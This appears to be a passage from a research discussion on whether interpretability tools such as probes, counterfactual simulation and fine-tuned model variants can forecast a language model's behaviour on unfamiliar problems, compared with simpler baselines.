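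In early results on a model with eight billion parameters, a probe on the last token of the problem was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and the reported margins of error are about 7 and 10 points, so the probe may hardly be better than chance. Counterfactual simulation did well under distribution shift in Huang and colleagues' tasks, but using it here requires first knowing which intermediate variables a model computes when it solves an olympiad problem.

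Li and colleagues' approach is hard to transfer for a different reason. It needs many models that behave alike on familiar data but differently on other data, and companies train few models at the largest scale. Companies could fine-tune many versions of one model, much as Wang and colleagues did. They could then use each version's activations on familiar prompts to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and record the prediction before testing it.

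Any such forecast also has to be more accurate than forecasts that take less work. In the parenthesis experiment, training settings alone were better predictors than attention heads whenever the settings were familiar. For a mathematics problem, the obvious alternative is to write a few variants and run the model on them, which requires no knowledge of its features.
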